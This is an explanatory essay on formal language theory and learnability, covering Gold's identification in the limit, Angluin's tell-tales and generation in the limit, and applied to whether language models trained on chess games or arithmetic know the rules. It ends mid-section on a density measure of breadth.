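# When does a trained neural network know a formal domain?

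## What is there to know in a formal domain?

In a formal domain, exact rules determine whether any string, move or step is correct. Examples include chess, arithmetic, the syntax of a programming language and the proof systems of logic. People usually learn some of the rules from a teacher or a book. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), is usually trained only on examples. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about when success after such training amounts to knowing the rules.

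In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks on 16 million human chess games, each written as a line of text beginning something like "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The networks were trained only to predict the next character and were given no board, list of pieces or rules. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so copying whole games does not explain the result. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained networks on large sets of games and found that they made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but also showed that an opponent can choose legal moves that lead such networks to make illegal ones. Whether a network like this knows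 the rules of chess depends on what there is to know, which formal language theory has the vocabulary to describe.

### A machine with two states

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, such as 0110. The empty string, which has no symbols, also counts. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) defines a formal language as a (usually infinite) set of strings over an alphabet. For example, the language of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s contains 0, 11, 0110 and the empty string (zero is even), but not 1, 10 or 111.

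Nobody can list every member of an infinite set, so a description has to be a grammar, a finite set of rules that determines exactly which strings belong. Five rules are enough for the binary strings with an even number of 1s. E stands for "an even number of 1s still to come" and O for "an odd number of 1s still to come". Every string starts as E, which can be replaced by 0E, 1O or nothing, and O can be replaced by 0O or 1E. The string 11 belongs to the language because E can become 1O, then 11E, then 11. The string 1 does not, because removing the O from 1O requires writing another 1.

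A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a finished string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Montana State University's teaching page *The Parts of a Finite State Automaton* describes the machine for this language. It has two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. The machine starts in the even state and accepts if it is there when the string ends. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. Given 1011, the machine moves from even to odd, stays at odd on the 0, returns to even, ends at odd, and rejects. In Merrill's notation, the machine is a tuple $\langle \Sigma, Q, q_0, \delta, F \rangle$, which lists the alphabet, the set of states, the start state, the function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each symbol and current state, and the set of accepting states. The machine classifies infinitely many strings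 correctly even though all five parts are finite.

It can do so because a state leaves out almost all of the past sequence, keeping only what affects which continuations the rules allow. The machine is in the same state after 0110 and after 0000000, although the strings look very different, because the rules allow the same continuations after both. States work the same way in larger domains.

| Domain | Symbols | A correct string | What the state holds |
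|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of 1s | 0 and 1 | 0110 | Whether the count so far is even or odd |
| Chess | Moves, such as e2e4 | A sequence of legal moves from the opening position | The position, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and the history that the draw rules need |
| Addition | Digits, + and = | 68+57=125 | After the equals sign, the sum and the digits already written |
| Proof checking | Symbols of a logical language | A list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference | The formulas proved so far |

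Two different orders of opening moves can lead to the same chess position, just as "68+57=" and "70+55=" have the same correct continuation. The two domains differ in how much a state has to record. Chess has finitely many positions, so a finite automaton could in principle recognize every legal game, though it would be far too large to write out, and the rulebook describes the same set much more briefly. Sums can be arbitrarily long, and no fixed number of states is enough to check them when they are written in the usual way. Merrill gives the standard simple example of this limit, strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A recognizer for these strings has to keep a count that can grow without bound, so it needs a counter or a stack in addition to its states.

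Checking a proof and finding one are very different problems. Heinz (2012), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, separates languages for which some program can correctly tell whether any string is a member from languages for which a program can confirm every member but may run forever on other strings. Correct proofs in a standard system belong to the first group. The provable statements of a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic do not, because no program can decide in every case whether a proof exists. So when proof counts as a formal domain, the exact rules are the ones for checking steps.

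### From examples to probabilities

Karvonen's networks learned by predicting the next symbol, the usual way of training a language model. The network takes the beginning of a training string and computes a score for every symbol that might follow, including a special symbol that marks the end of the string. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that really came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next examples, repeating this millions of times. The procedure never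 refers to a rule or shows the network an incorrect string labelled as incorrect.

The result is a probability distribution over strings, which is how Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, define a language model. The probability of a whole string $y$ with symbols $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the ones before it, and of the end symbol:

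$$p(y) = p(\text{end} \mid y)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after an even number of 1s a model gives 0.4 to the symbol 0, 0.4 to the symbol 1 and 0.2 to ending, and that after an odd number it gives 0.5 to each digit and nothing to ending. The string 11 then has probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04. The string 1 has probability zero, and so does every other string outside the language. (The rules of this language never forbid a digit. All they forbid is stopping at the wrong moment.)

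A network with a softmax cannot match that model exactly, because softmax never produces a zero, so every string gets some probability. If the network gives 0.001 to ending after an odd number of 1s and splits the rest equally between the digits, the incorrect string 1 has probability 0.0004, while the correct string of eight 1s has about 0.0003. Some incorrect strings are more likely than correct ones simply because they are shorter.

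So the model does not by itself pick out a set of strings. To get one, an investigator has to add an acceptance threshold, a probability above which a symbol or string counts as allowed. In the example, no threshold on whole strings works, but a threshold of 0.01 on each next symbol recovers the language perfectly. Choosing a threshold is easy when the answer is known in advance, but Balogh and Jelasity object that such thresholds are ad hoc in practice. Many experiments grade language models as classifiers of strings. Borenstein and colleagues consider this a category mismatch and compare distributions with distributions instead. Heinz cautions that a number attached to a sentence may express how often it occurs or how well formed it is, which are different claims. In the records of strong chess players, for example, a legal blunder and an illegal move can both be very rare.

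A model whose next-symbol probabilities add up to 1 at every step can still give all finite strings a total probability below 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example over the symbols a and b in which the model never ends a string once it has produced a b. Every finite string containing a b therefore has probability zero, and the missing probability belongs to infinite sequences.

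### Soundness, breadth and the training distribution

To produce output, a model also needs a decoding policy, a procedure that chooses one symbol from the probabilities. The simplest policy always chooses the most likely symbol. Soundness means producing only strings or moves that the rules allow, and Balogh and Jelasity define it for a model together with its policy. Write $W(s)$ for the set of valid next moves after a sequence $s$, and $m(s)$ for the move that the policy picks. The model is sound if $m(s)$ is in $W(s)$ for every valid sequence $s$ that has a valid continuation. The definition covers every valid sequence, including those that no player has ever reached, so a single counterexample refutes soundness, and high average accuracy is not enough to establish it. If errors were independent, a network that makes 40 moves per game, 99.8% of them legal on average, would still play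 an illegal move in about one game out of thirteen.

A sound program may produce very little of a language. One that prints 0, 00, 000 and so on never leaves the language of even counts and never repeats itself, but it produces only one of the $2^{n-1}$ correct strings of each length $n$. It lacks breadth, the ability to produce all, or a large share, of what the rules allow. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a tension between breadth and soundness, which it calls "validity". A generator can avoid invalid strings by keeping to a narrow part of the language, but trying to cover more risks producing strings outside it. There is more than one way to measure the share covered. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) distinguishes coverage along a ranking of the strings, say from the most to the least common,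 from coverage inside every sufficiently large local region. The local measure is stricter because good coverage elsewhere cannot make up for a large hole.

Soundness and breadth relate a model to the rules, whereas the terms "in distribution" and "out of distribution" relate test strings to the model's training data. A test string is in distribution if it comes from the same source as the training strings, even if the network has never seen that particular string. It is out of distribution if it is unlike them, for example because it is longer or was sampled differently. For a network trained on human chess games, a position reached by thirty random legal moves a side is out of distribution, although it is still a legal position. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) gives the example of addition, where more digits make the input larger but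 leave the rule unchanged. The training data alone determines the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar cases, so someone who had only the rules of addition or chess could not say where it lies. Performance beyond that boundary is therefore evidence of whether a network has the rule or something that merely matches it on familiar cases.

Failure there does not prove that a network lacks knowledge of the domain, though. People who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the actual use of it, which also depends on memory, attention and chance errors. Competence is what a system's knowledge enables it to do in principle, and an observer has to infer it from performance that includes mistakes. It is disputed whether a network's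 errors should be excused in the same way as a person's.

### Four senses of "knows the domain"

People who say that a network knows chess or arithmetic may mean that it gives correct outputs, has the right internal structure, can state the rules, or can extend them to new cases. Evidence for one of these often doesn't establish the others.

Correct outputs are the easiest to check but also the easiest to fake, because they can be memorized. A table with the verdict for every string of 0s and 1s up to length 20 has 2,097,151 entries and gives the right answer for every string in that range. A finite automaton can also memorize. Merrill explains that one can always be built to fit a finite sample of labelled strings, by giving each string its own path through a tree of states. The automaton grows in proportion to the sample and does not generalize beyond it.

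The table lacks the right kind of internal structure. The two-state machine has a state that changes with every 1 and stays the same with every 0, and its verdict depends on that state. A network would have the corresponding structure if some pattern in its internal activity behaved the same way and its outputs depended on that pattern. This dependence is essential because a pattern that an investigator can read out of the network may have no effect on what the network does next.

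Being able to state the rules is a separate ability. Chomsky held that every speaker has mastered a grammar but may be unaware of its rules, unable to become aware of them, and wrong in what they report about it. Experiments with artificial grammars suggest a similar gap between performance and awareness. In these experiments, people look at strings that follow hidden rules and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. In one result that the survey *Unconscious knowledge* quotes, participants who said they were literally guessing were right 65% of the time, which is better than chance. But *Concurrent visual sequence learning* cites evidence from Perruchet and Pacton that such people may have learned no grammar at all and may instead have conscious knowledge of fragments, such as which pairs of letters occur together. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured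 rules* (2025) raises two possibilities for language models that sort objects as accurately as people do. The models might be computing some complicated function that approximates the rule, or they might be using the rule but be unable to put it into words.

The opposite gap also exists, even in the strongest current systems, which can identify a rule correctly but fail to follow it. In *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that an agent can complete only by following a given rule, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98.0% of multiple-choice questions about the rule before acting in the robot tasks, but succeeded in only 19.6% of the matching runs. Some of that shortfall is presumably due to the difficulty of controlling a robot. The gap was smaller but still wide on computer tasks, where the figures were 97.3% and 57.7%.

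Most people who contrast knowing a rule with remembering its instances are probably thinking of the ability to extend the rule to new cases, which comes in degrees. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess network whose training signal left out every reply to a check, although the replies stayed in the games that the network read. When the king was in check, this network put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king had not been under attack, compared with 2% for a normally trained network. Yet where several replies were legal, the legal reply it ranked highest matched the human player's move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normally trained network and 30% by chance. The network had carried over a good deal about which replies are sensible, but much less of the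 rule that the king must get out of check.

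## When can examples alone identify the rules?

A network that learns chess from legal games never sees an illegal one, so many different sets of rules fit everything it has seen. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, describe two extreme finite automata that fit any sample of correct strings. One accepts only the strings in the sample, and the other has a single state and accepts every string. We can't learn anything from either about where the strings came from. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proved that for most of the classes of languages that linguists and computer scientists care about, a learner who keeps receiving correct strings is not guaranteed to eventually settle on the right language.

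### Gold's model

Gold's model works like a game between a learner and an adversary. Both know a list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one of them, $K$, and shows its strings one at a time. The order is up to the adversary, as long as every string in $K$ turns up eventually and no other string ever does. After each string the learner names a candidate. Write $i_t$ for the number of the candidate that the learner names at step $t$. In the formulation of *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), the learner identifies $K$ in the limit if there is a finite step $t^*$ such that

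$$L_{i_t} = K \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

A learner identifies a class of languages if it succeeds on every language in the class and for every order the adversary may choose. The model puts no limit on computing time, memory or the number of wrong guesses.

The learner also doesn't have to detect when it has succeeded. For example, a learner for the class of all finite languages can always output exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. If the language is {0, 11}, its output is correct from the time both strings have appeared, but it can't rule out a third string. Gold also defined a stricter standard that requires the learner to announce when it has finished, and no learner can meet that standard for the class of finite languages.

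Some classes of infinite languages are easy to identify too. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives the example of the multiples of $i$, with one language for each positive integer $i$. The learner tracks the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen and guesses the multiples of that divisor. If it sees 24, then 36, then 30, it guesses the multiples of 24, then of 12, then of 6. The divisor can fall only finitely many times, and it ends at $i$. Any class with finitely many languages is also identifiable.

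### A class that no learner can identify

For each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, let $H_i$ be the half-line of all integers from $-i$ upward. The class consists of these half-lines together with $\mathbb{Z}$, the set of all integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the negative result for a larger class, the infinite arithmetic progressions. The half-lines are progressions with step 1.

Suppose that some learner identifies every language in the class. The adversary starts listing 0, 1, 2 and so on, as if the language were $H_0$. If this went on forever it would be a complete listing of $H_0$, so the learner must name $H_0$ at some point. The adversary then shows −1 and carries on with the positive numbers from where it stopped. Now everything fits $H_1$, and the learner must at some point name $H_1$. The adversary responds with −2, and so on. Against one particular learner, the game might begin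 like this:

| Phase | Integers that the adversary shows | Guess that ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | $H_0$ |
| 2 | −1, 3, 4, 5 | $H_1$ |
| 3 | −2, 6 | $H_2$ |
| 4 | −3, 7, 8 | $H_3$ |

Every phase is finite and adds at least one new non-negative integer, and every phase after the first also adds the next negative integer. The whole sequence therefore lists all the integers, so it is a permitted presentation of $\mathbb{Z}$. But the learner names a half-line at the end of every phase, so it never settles on $\mathbb{Z}$, which contradicts the assumption.

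The half-lines are easy to identify without $\mathbb{Z}$, and $\mathbb{Z}$ by itself is trivial. For the half-lines, a learner can name the one that starts at the smallest number so far (or at 0, if it has seen no negative number). But no learner can identify the half-lines and $\mathbb{Z}$ together, and *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) shows the same for the sets {1, …, *i*} combined with the set of all positive integers. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, let the learner name a list of $k$ languages at each step, and prove that identification is then possible exactly when the class is a union of $k$ identifiable classes. A list of two is therefore enough for the half-lines and $\mathbb{Z}$, although the learner never finds out which of its two guesses is right.

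By Gold's theorem, a class of languages is not identifiable from correct strings alone if it contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. The adversary shows a finite piece of the infinite language until the learner names exactly that piece, and then adds another string. The regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata recognize, include every finite language and also infinite ones such as the binary strings with an even number of 1s. The theorem therefore applies to the regular languages and to any class that contains them.

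A learner can still identify the even-count language, but only if it fails on some finite languages, because a learner that identifies every finite language must fail on every infinite one for at least one order of presentation. That is probably a good trade for anyone who wants a rule and not a table of instances.

### Tell-tales

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes are identifiable from correct strings. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, give a compact statement of her theorem. Each language $L$ in the class needs a finite subset $T_L$, called a tell-tale, such that no language $L'$ in the class satisfies

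$$T_L \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

In other words, once the learner has seen the tell-tale, no smaller candidate inside $L$ can account for the data.

The tell-tale of the half-line $H_i$ is the single number $-i$, because any half-line that contains $-i$ contains all of $H_i$. $\mathbb{Z}$ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member and so fits inside some half-line, which leaves out infinitely many integers. A single language without a tell-tale makes the class unidentifiable, because the adversary can then play the game shown in the table.

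If every language does have a tell-tale, the learner names the first language on the list that contains all the strings so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Suppose the true language is $K$. Its tell-tale appears after finitely many steps, and from then on $K$ is available as a guess. Only finitely many languages come before it on the list. If one of them lacks some string of $K$, that string eventually appears and rules it out. If one of them, $L$, contains all of $K$ and more, then $K$ can't contain all of $L$'s tell-tale $T_L$, because no language on the list that contains $T_L$ is a proper subset of $L$. Part of $T_L$ therefore never appears, so the learner never names $L$.

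The argument assumes that the tell-tales are available. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) says that an oracle supplying them is crucial to Angluin's algorithm. A program without an oracle needs a procedure for listing them. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) connects the tell-tale condition to machine teaching, the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples. A countable class of languages is identifiable exactly when a teacher can choose a finite set of strings from each language so that no two languages each contain the other's set.

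### Negative examples

Suppose the adversary has to show every string and label each one as belonging to the language or not. Gold proved that every class whose members can be listed is then identifiable. The learner names the first candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate disagrees with the true language about some string, and that string permanently rules it out when it appears. With correct strings alone, the same procedure can get stuck on a candidate that is too large, because no correct string ever contradicts it. Labels solve the half-line problem. The learner names $\mathbb{Z}$ until it sees an integer that doesn't belong, and if that integer is −7, only $H_0$ to $H_6$ remain.

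Next-symbol training doesn't label strings as legal or illegal, but a program that rejects illegal moves would. It also matters whether the learner knows which examples are negative. Li and colleagues consider a learner that sees pairs of strings, exactly one of which belongs to the language, without being told which. Every pair contains a negative example, but with error-free data this learner can identify fewer classes of languages than one that sees only correct strings. For example, if the candidates are two infinite languages with no strings in common, a single correct string identifies the language, but a stream of pairs with one string from each remains consistent with both, however long it continues.

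Pairs can work better than single strings when some of the data are wrong. One example is the class of all languages that leave out exactly one string. No learner can identify this class from a stream of strings in the language if the stream may contain even one error. A learner that sees pairs can identify it despite any finite number of errors, because every correct pair contains the missing string.

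A learner could also ask questions, such as whether a particular string belongs to the language or whether a proposed description is correct. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1987) gave efficient methods for such learners in several formal domains, including the regular languages.

### Random samples

Gold's adversary can pick the most misleading order for each learner, which ordinary sources of data presumably don't do. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, replaced the adversary with chance. His candidates are stochastic grammars, whose rules carry probabilities, so that each grammar $G$ gives every string a definite probability. The strings in the sample are independent draws from one of these grammars. Each grammar also has a prior probability $P(G)$, which is usually higher for simpler grammars. After strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the learner names the grammar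 with the largest value of

$$P(G)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(x_j \mid G).$$

Horning's worked example uses the even-count language, with *a* for 1 and *b* for 0, and without the empty string. The sample has ten strings, including *b*, *aa*, *baba* and *abba*, with 32 symbols in total. He compared the grammar for this language with a universal grammar that generates every non-empty string of *a*'s and *b*'s. The universal grammar is simpler, with a complexity of 15 bits on Horning's measure against 23 for the even-count grammar, where each bit halves the prior probability. But the universal grammar has four equally likely options at every step, so it needs 2 bits per symbol, or 64 bits for the sample. The even-count grammar has three options, so it needs about 1.58 bits per symbol, or 50.56 bits. The totals are 79 bits for the universal grammar and 73.56 for the even-count grammar, which makes the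 even-count grammar about 44 times as probable.

The universal grammar is consistent with every string in the sample, but it becomes less probable than the right grammar because it spreads its probability over many strings that never appear. Their absence therefore serves partly as negative evidence. Horning proved that the probability of his procedure choosing any grammar other than the best one approaches zero as the sample grows. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that generate exactly the distribution the sample is drawn from. A badly chosen prior delays learning but doesn't prevent it, as long as it gives the right grammar a probability above zero.

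Horning's procedure depends on strong assumptions. He singled out one of them, that the strings are independent. He thought this almost certainly held for pictures from bubble chambers (a kind of particle detector), might be a good approximation for speech recognition, and failed completely in some other applications. The procedure also requires candidate grammars that specify exact probabilities, and it is hard to see what grammar would do that for the moves of human chess players.

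Random sampling is not enough without some knowledge of the distribution. *On the Limits of Language Generation* shows that if a class isn't identifiable in Gold's sense, then no learner can identify it at any rate from random samples whose distribution is unknown. For example, a distribution over all the integers can make the very negative ones so rare that a long sample looks as if it came from a half-line. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, showed that it is enough to know a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. If each draw from $\mathbb{Z}$ has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being −5, then the chance of missing −5 in 10,000 draws is below 1 in 20,000, so a learner that hasn't seen it by then can reasonably conclude that it isn't in the language.

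The other standard approach is to accept a description that is nearly right. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the learner receives random labelled examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it has to produce a description that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of further examples from the same source. For a finite class of $N$ candidates that includes the right one, any learner that picks a candidate consistent with all the labels meets this standard after

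$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln N + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. The reason is that a candidate with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are about $10^{23}$ automata with ten states and a fixed start state over a two-symbol alphabet, so about 5,800 labelled strings are enough for 99% confidence of an error rate below 1%.

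That number is surprisingly small, but it is enough only for accuracy on the source that supplied the examples. If the source never produces strings longer than 50 symbols, a learner can satisfy the definition and be wrong about every longer string. Finding a consistent automaton can also be very hard. Bordais and Neider note that fitting an automaton with a limited number of states to labelled strings has been known to be NP-complete since the 1970s, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

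### Characteristic samples

Although the problem is hard in the worst case, well-chosen examples make it easy for finite automata. A characteristic sample is a finite set of labelled strings from which a particular algorithm recovers the right language, even when it is also given any number of other correctly labelled strings.

For the even-count language, five strings are enough. The empty string, 0 and 11 belong to the language, and 1 and 10 don't. The algorithm begins with Merrill's memorizing tree and merges states wherever their labels don't conflict. The state after 0 merges with the start state. The state after 1 becomes a second state because the empty string is in the language and 1 is not. The state after 10 also conflicts with the start state, so it merges with the state after 1, and the state after 11 merges with the start state. The result is the two-state machine. For an automaton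 with more states, the sample contains a short string that leads to each state, the extensions of these strings by one symbol, and endings that distinguish the states. The size of the sample grows only polynomially with the number of states.

The five strings identify the language only for an algorithm that merges in this way. A learner that memorized them would fit them just as well, as would infinitely many larger automata. Limiting the number of states removes this dependence on the algorithm. Bordais and Neider give the standard result that if two automata with at most $n$ states each recognize different languages, they disagree on some string of length at most $2n-2$. Labels for the seven binary strings of length at most 2 therefore single out the even-count language among those recognized by automata with at most two states.

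Context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of its neighbours, have no such guarantee. If samples of polynomial size always existed for them, a program could decide whether two grammars generate the same language by checking all strings up to a computable length, but no program can decide this.

### Seeing the computation

Text about formal domains often contains more than correct strings, such as intermediate steps in proofs and comments in source code. Papazov and Flammarion's *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) added observations of the computation to Gold's framework. Peng, Saberi and Velegkas then proved in *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* (ICLR 2026) that every language a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) can recognize is identifiable in the limit if each string comes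 with a perfect trace of the machine that accepts it.

For a finite automaton, the trace is the sequence of states the machine visits. The string 101 from the even-count language comes with the trace even, odd, odd, even. Together with the traces of 0 and 11, it shows what each symbol does in each state, which fully describes the machine. For a Turing machine, the trace also contains the contents of the memory tape and the position of the reading head at every step, so it can be far longer than the string. Traces help so much because the learner is more or less watching the rules operate. Peng and colleagues also let an adversary corrupt the traces, and found that how much error a learner can tolerate depends on the class of languages.

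In July 2026, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, showed that much less information is enough. They attach one of a small number of colours to each prefix of a string, including the empty prefix and the whole string. With an alphabet of $k$ symbols, $k+1$ colours make any countable class identifiable. The colour is a number that counts the symbols that can come next and still lead to a correct string, plus 1 if the prefix is already a correct string itself. (Prefixes that lead nowhere get the colour 1.)

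A variant of the half-line problem shows how the colours work. One candidate language contains all binary strings, and for each $i$ another contains the strings that don't begin with $i$ ones. Suppose the true language excludes strings beginning with 111. After the prefix 11, which is itself correct, only a 0 can follow, so the colour is 2. In the language of all binary strings, either digit can follow, so the colour is 3. Once the learner sees a string beginning with 11, the colour rules out the language of all binary strings.

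So the traces contain negative information, because the learner can tell from them that some continuation is forbidden without seeing any forbidden string. For infinite regular languages, Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju prove that two colours are enough. With a larger set of colours, identification is still possible for infinite languages when each trace contains a limited number of errors. These theorems show that suitable annotations exist for every class, but not that the comments and explanations in real training data are suitable. The learner also has to know in advance how strings would be coloured under each candidate language.

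### From classes of languages to a single network

Researchers have long used Gold's theorem in arguments about how children learn to speak. As Johnson (2004) describes the reasoning, if children receive no negative information, something else must stop them from settling on too expressive a language, and rationalists conclude that this must be an innate ability specific to language. Johnson also notes that people disagree about exactly what the theorem shows.

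Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe learnability as a property of a class of languages. Any single language is trivially learnable, by a learner that always names that language whatever the data are. So whether chess is learnable from legal games, in Gold's sense, is an interesting question only once we specify which other games the learner must be able to distinguish from chess. It is also unclear whether Gold's negative results apply to a particular neural network. A network with a fixed number of weights, each stored with fixed precision, can compute only finitely many functions, and every finite class is identifiable.

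The positive results don't transfer easily either. They concern ideal learners that compare candidates one by one and settle on the right answer after a finite but unspecified number of examples. Neural networks are trained by small adjustments to their weights, and the theorems don't establish whether 16 million chess games would be enough for that procedure. Applying Gold's definition to a language model also requires choosing a threshold for which strings count as accepted. We therefore have to study a given network to find out whether it has learned a given language. Valid output alone isn't enough evidence, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a system can learn to produce only new, valid strings even for classes of languages that no learner can identify.

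## Can a system produce only valid strings without identifying the rules?

In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game, with its list of candidates and its hidden language $K$, but gave the learner an easier task. After each string that the adversary shows, the learner outputs a string of its own instead of naming a candidate. Write $S_t$ for the set of strings that the adversary has shown by step $t$, and $a_t$ for the learner's output. The learner generates from $K$ in the limit if there is a finite step $t^*$ such that

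$$a_t \in K \setminus S_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

From that step on, every output is a correct string that the adversary hasn't shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm achieves this for every countable list of infinite languages and every order of presentation. The languages must be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new strings. The list could contain every infinite regular language, even though no learner can identify that class.

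The learner gets no feedback on its outputs. It can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it can't check whether a string belongs to $K$, because it hasn't identified which candidate is $K$.

### Critical languages

A system that outputs strings from the first candidate containing the whole sample can get stuck on a candidate that is larger than $K$, and some of its outputs may then be invalid. If two candidates both contain the sample and one lies inside the other, the smaller one is safer to use.

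Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm applies this idea to the whole list. They call a candidate $L_n$ critical at step $t$ if it contains $S_t$ and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains $S_t$. Each critical language therefore lies inside the critical languages before it, so they form a nested chain:

$$L_{n_1} \supseteq L_{n_2} \supseteq L_{n_3} \supseteq \cdots$$

At step $t$ the algorithm considers only the first $t$ candidates. It takes the last critical language among them, goes through that language's strings in some fixed order, and outputs the first one the adversary hasn't shown.

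For example, let $L_i$ be the multiples of $i$, and suppose the adversary has picked the multiples of 6 and shows 24, 36, 30, 12, 48 and 18. At step 1 the algorithm can consider only $L_1$, which contains every positive integer, so it outputs 1, which is wrong. From step 2 to step 5 the last critical language it can consider is $L_2$, so it outputs 2, which is also wrong. $L_3$ contains the sample too, but it isn't critical because it doesn't lie inside $L_2$. At step 6 the algorithm can also consider $L_6$. This language is critical because it lies inside $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$, the only earlier candidates that still fit the sample, so the algorithm outputs 6.

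To see why this works in general, suppose $K$ is $L_z$. As in Angluin's argument, every earlier candidate that lacks some string of $K$ eventually drops out. The remaining earlier candidates contain all of $K$, so $K$ is critical from then on. Once the algorithm has also reached $L_z$, the last critical language is either $K$ or a later language in the chain, which is a subset of $K$. Every output is then valid, although the algorithm never identifies which language in the chain is $K$.

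A program cannot always decide whether one infinite language is contained in another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore also give a version that compares the candidate languages on only a finite set of strings, which it extends as needed. Their proof is about an ideal learner with a list of candidates, so it is not evidence that neural networks work this way.

### Always naming a larger integer

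The half-lines and $\mathbb{Z}$ are very easy to generate from, even though no learner can identify all of them. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, point out that the learner can name any integer larger than all those it has seen. Every candidate that contains 5 also contains 6, 7 and so on, so the learner's output is valid from the first step onward. But the learner never identifies the language. If the adversary starts with 0, the learner also never produces a negative number, even when the language is $\mathbb{Z}$.

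In this class every output is certain to be valid, but in other classes the learner has to output strings that might be invalid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of languages that each consist of an infinite arithmetic progression and a finite set of arbitrary extra integers. No new integer is ever certain to belong, because the whole sample so far might consist of extras. But a learner can take the two largest numbers it has seen, $i < j$, and output $2j - i$. Once the adversary has shown all the extras and some larger members of the progression, every output is valid, though the learner can't tell when that has happened.

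### The price of breadth

A learner that only names larger integers is sound but lacks breadth. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* proves that no generator can have both properties for the half-line class, even under a fairly lenient definition of breadth. In this definition, the adversary stops at some point and the generator continues alone. The generator may still make finitely many errors, but its outputs before and after that point, together with the adversary's strings, must cover all of $K$.

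The adversary uses the same phases as in the proof for identification, but ends each one when the generator, if left alone, would produce only finitely many integers outside the current half-line. Every phase ends because otherwise the generator would fail on that half-line. The whole sequence again lists $\mathbb{Z}$. At the end of each phase, infinitely many negative integers have not appeared, and the generator would produce only finitely many of them. This happens infinitely often, so the generator does not achieve breadth on $\mathbb{Z}$.

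Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to all countable classes. A generator can eventually produce exactly the unseen strings of $K$, for every $K$ in a class, if and only if the class is identifiable. Their proof covers any property that a generator can have for at most one language in the class at a time. One such property is having a strictly lower error rate on $K$ than on every other language in the class, so if the class isn't identifiable, no generator is guaranteed to eventually achieve this.

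If the generator may miss finitely many strings, the task becomes possible for a few more classes, such as the class containing $\mathbb{Z}$ and every set formed by removing one integer from it, but not for the regular languages. If the generator must also eventually stop changing the set of strings it can produce, as it would under a training procedure that converges, even this weaker breadth requires an identifiable class. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves a similar trade-off for randomly drawn examples and a large family of generators that includes next-symbol predictors. It also shows that with negative examples, soundness and full breadth are possible together for every countable class.

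A generator that misses infinitely many strings may still cover a large share of the language. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei measure that share by listing the strings of $K$ in a fixed order $k_1, k_2, \dots$ and looking at longer and longer stretches of the list. If $O$ is the set of all the generator's outputs, its lower density is

$$\liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{|O \cap \{k_1, \dots, k_n\}|}{n}.$$

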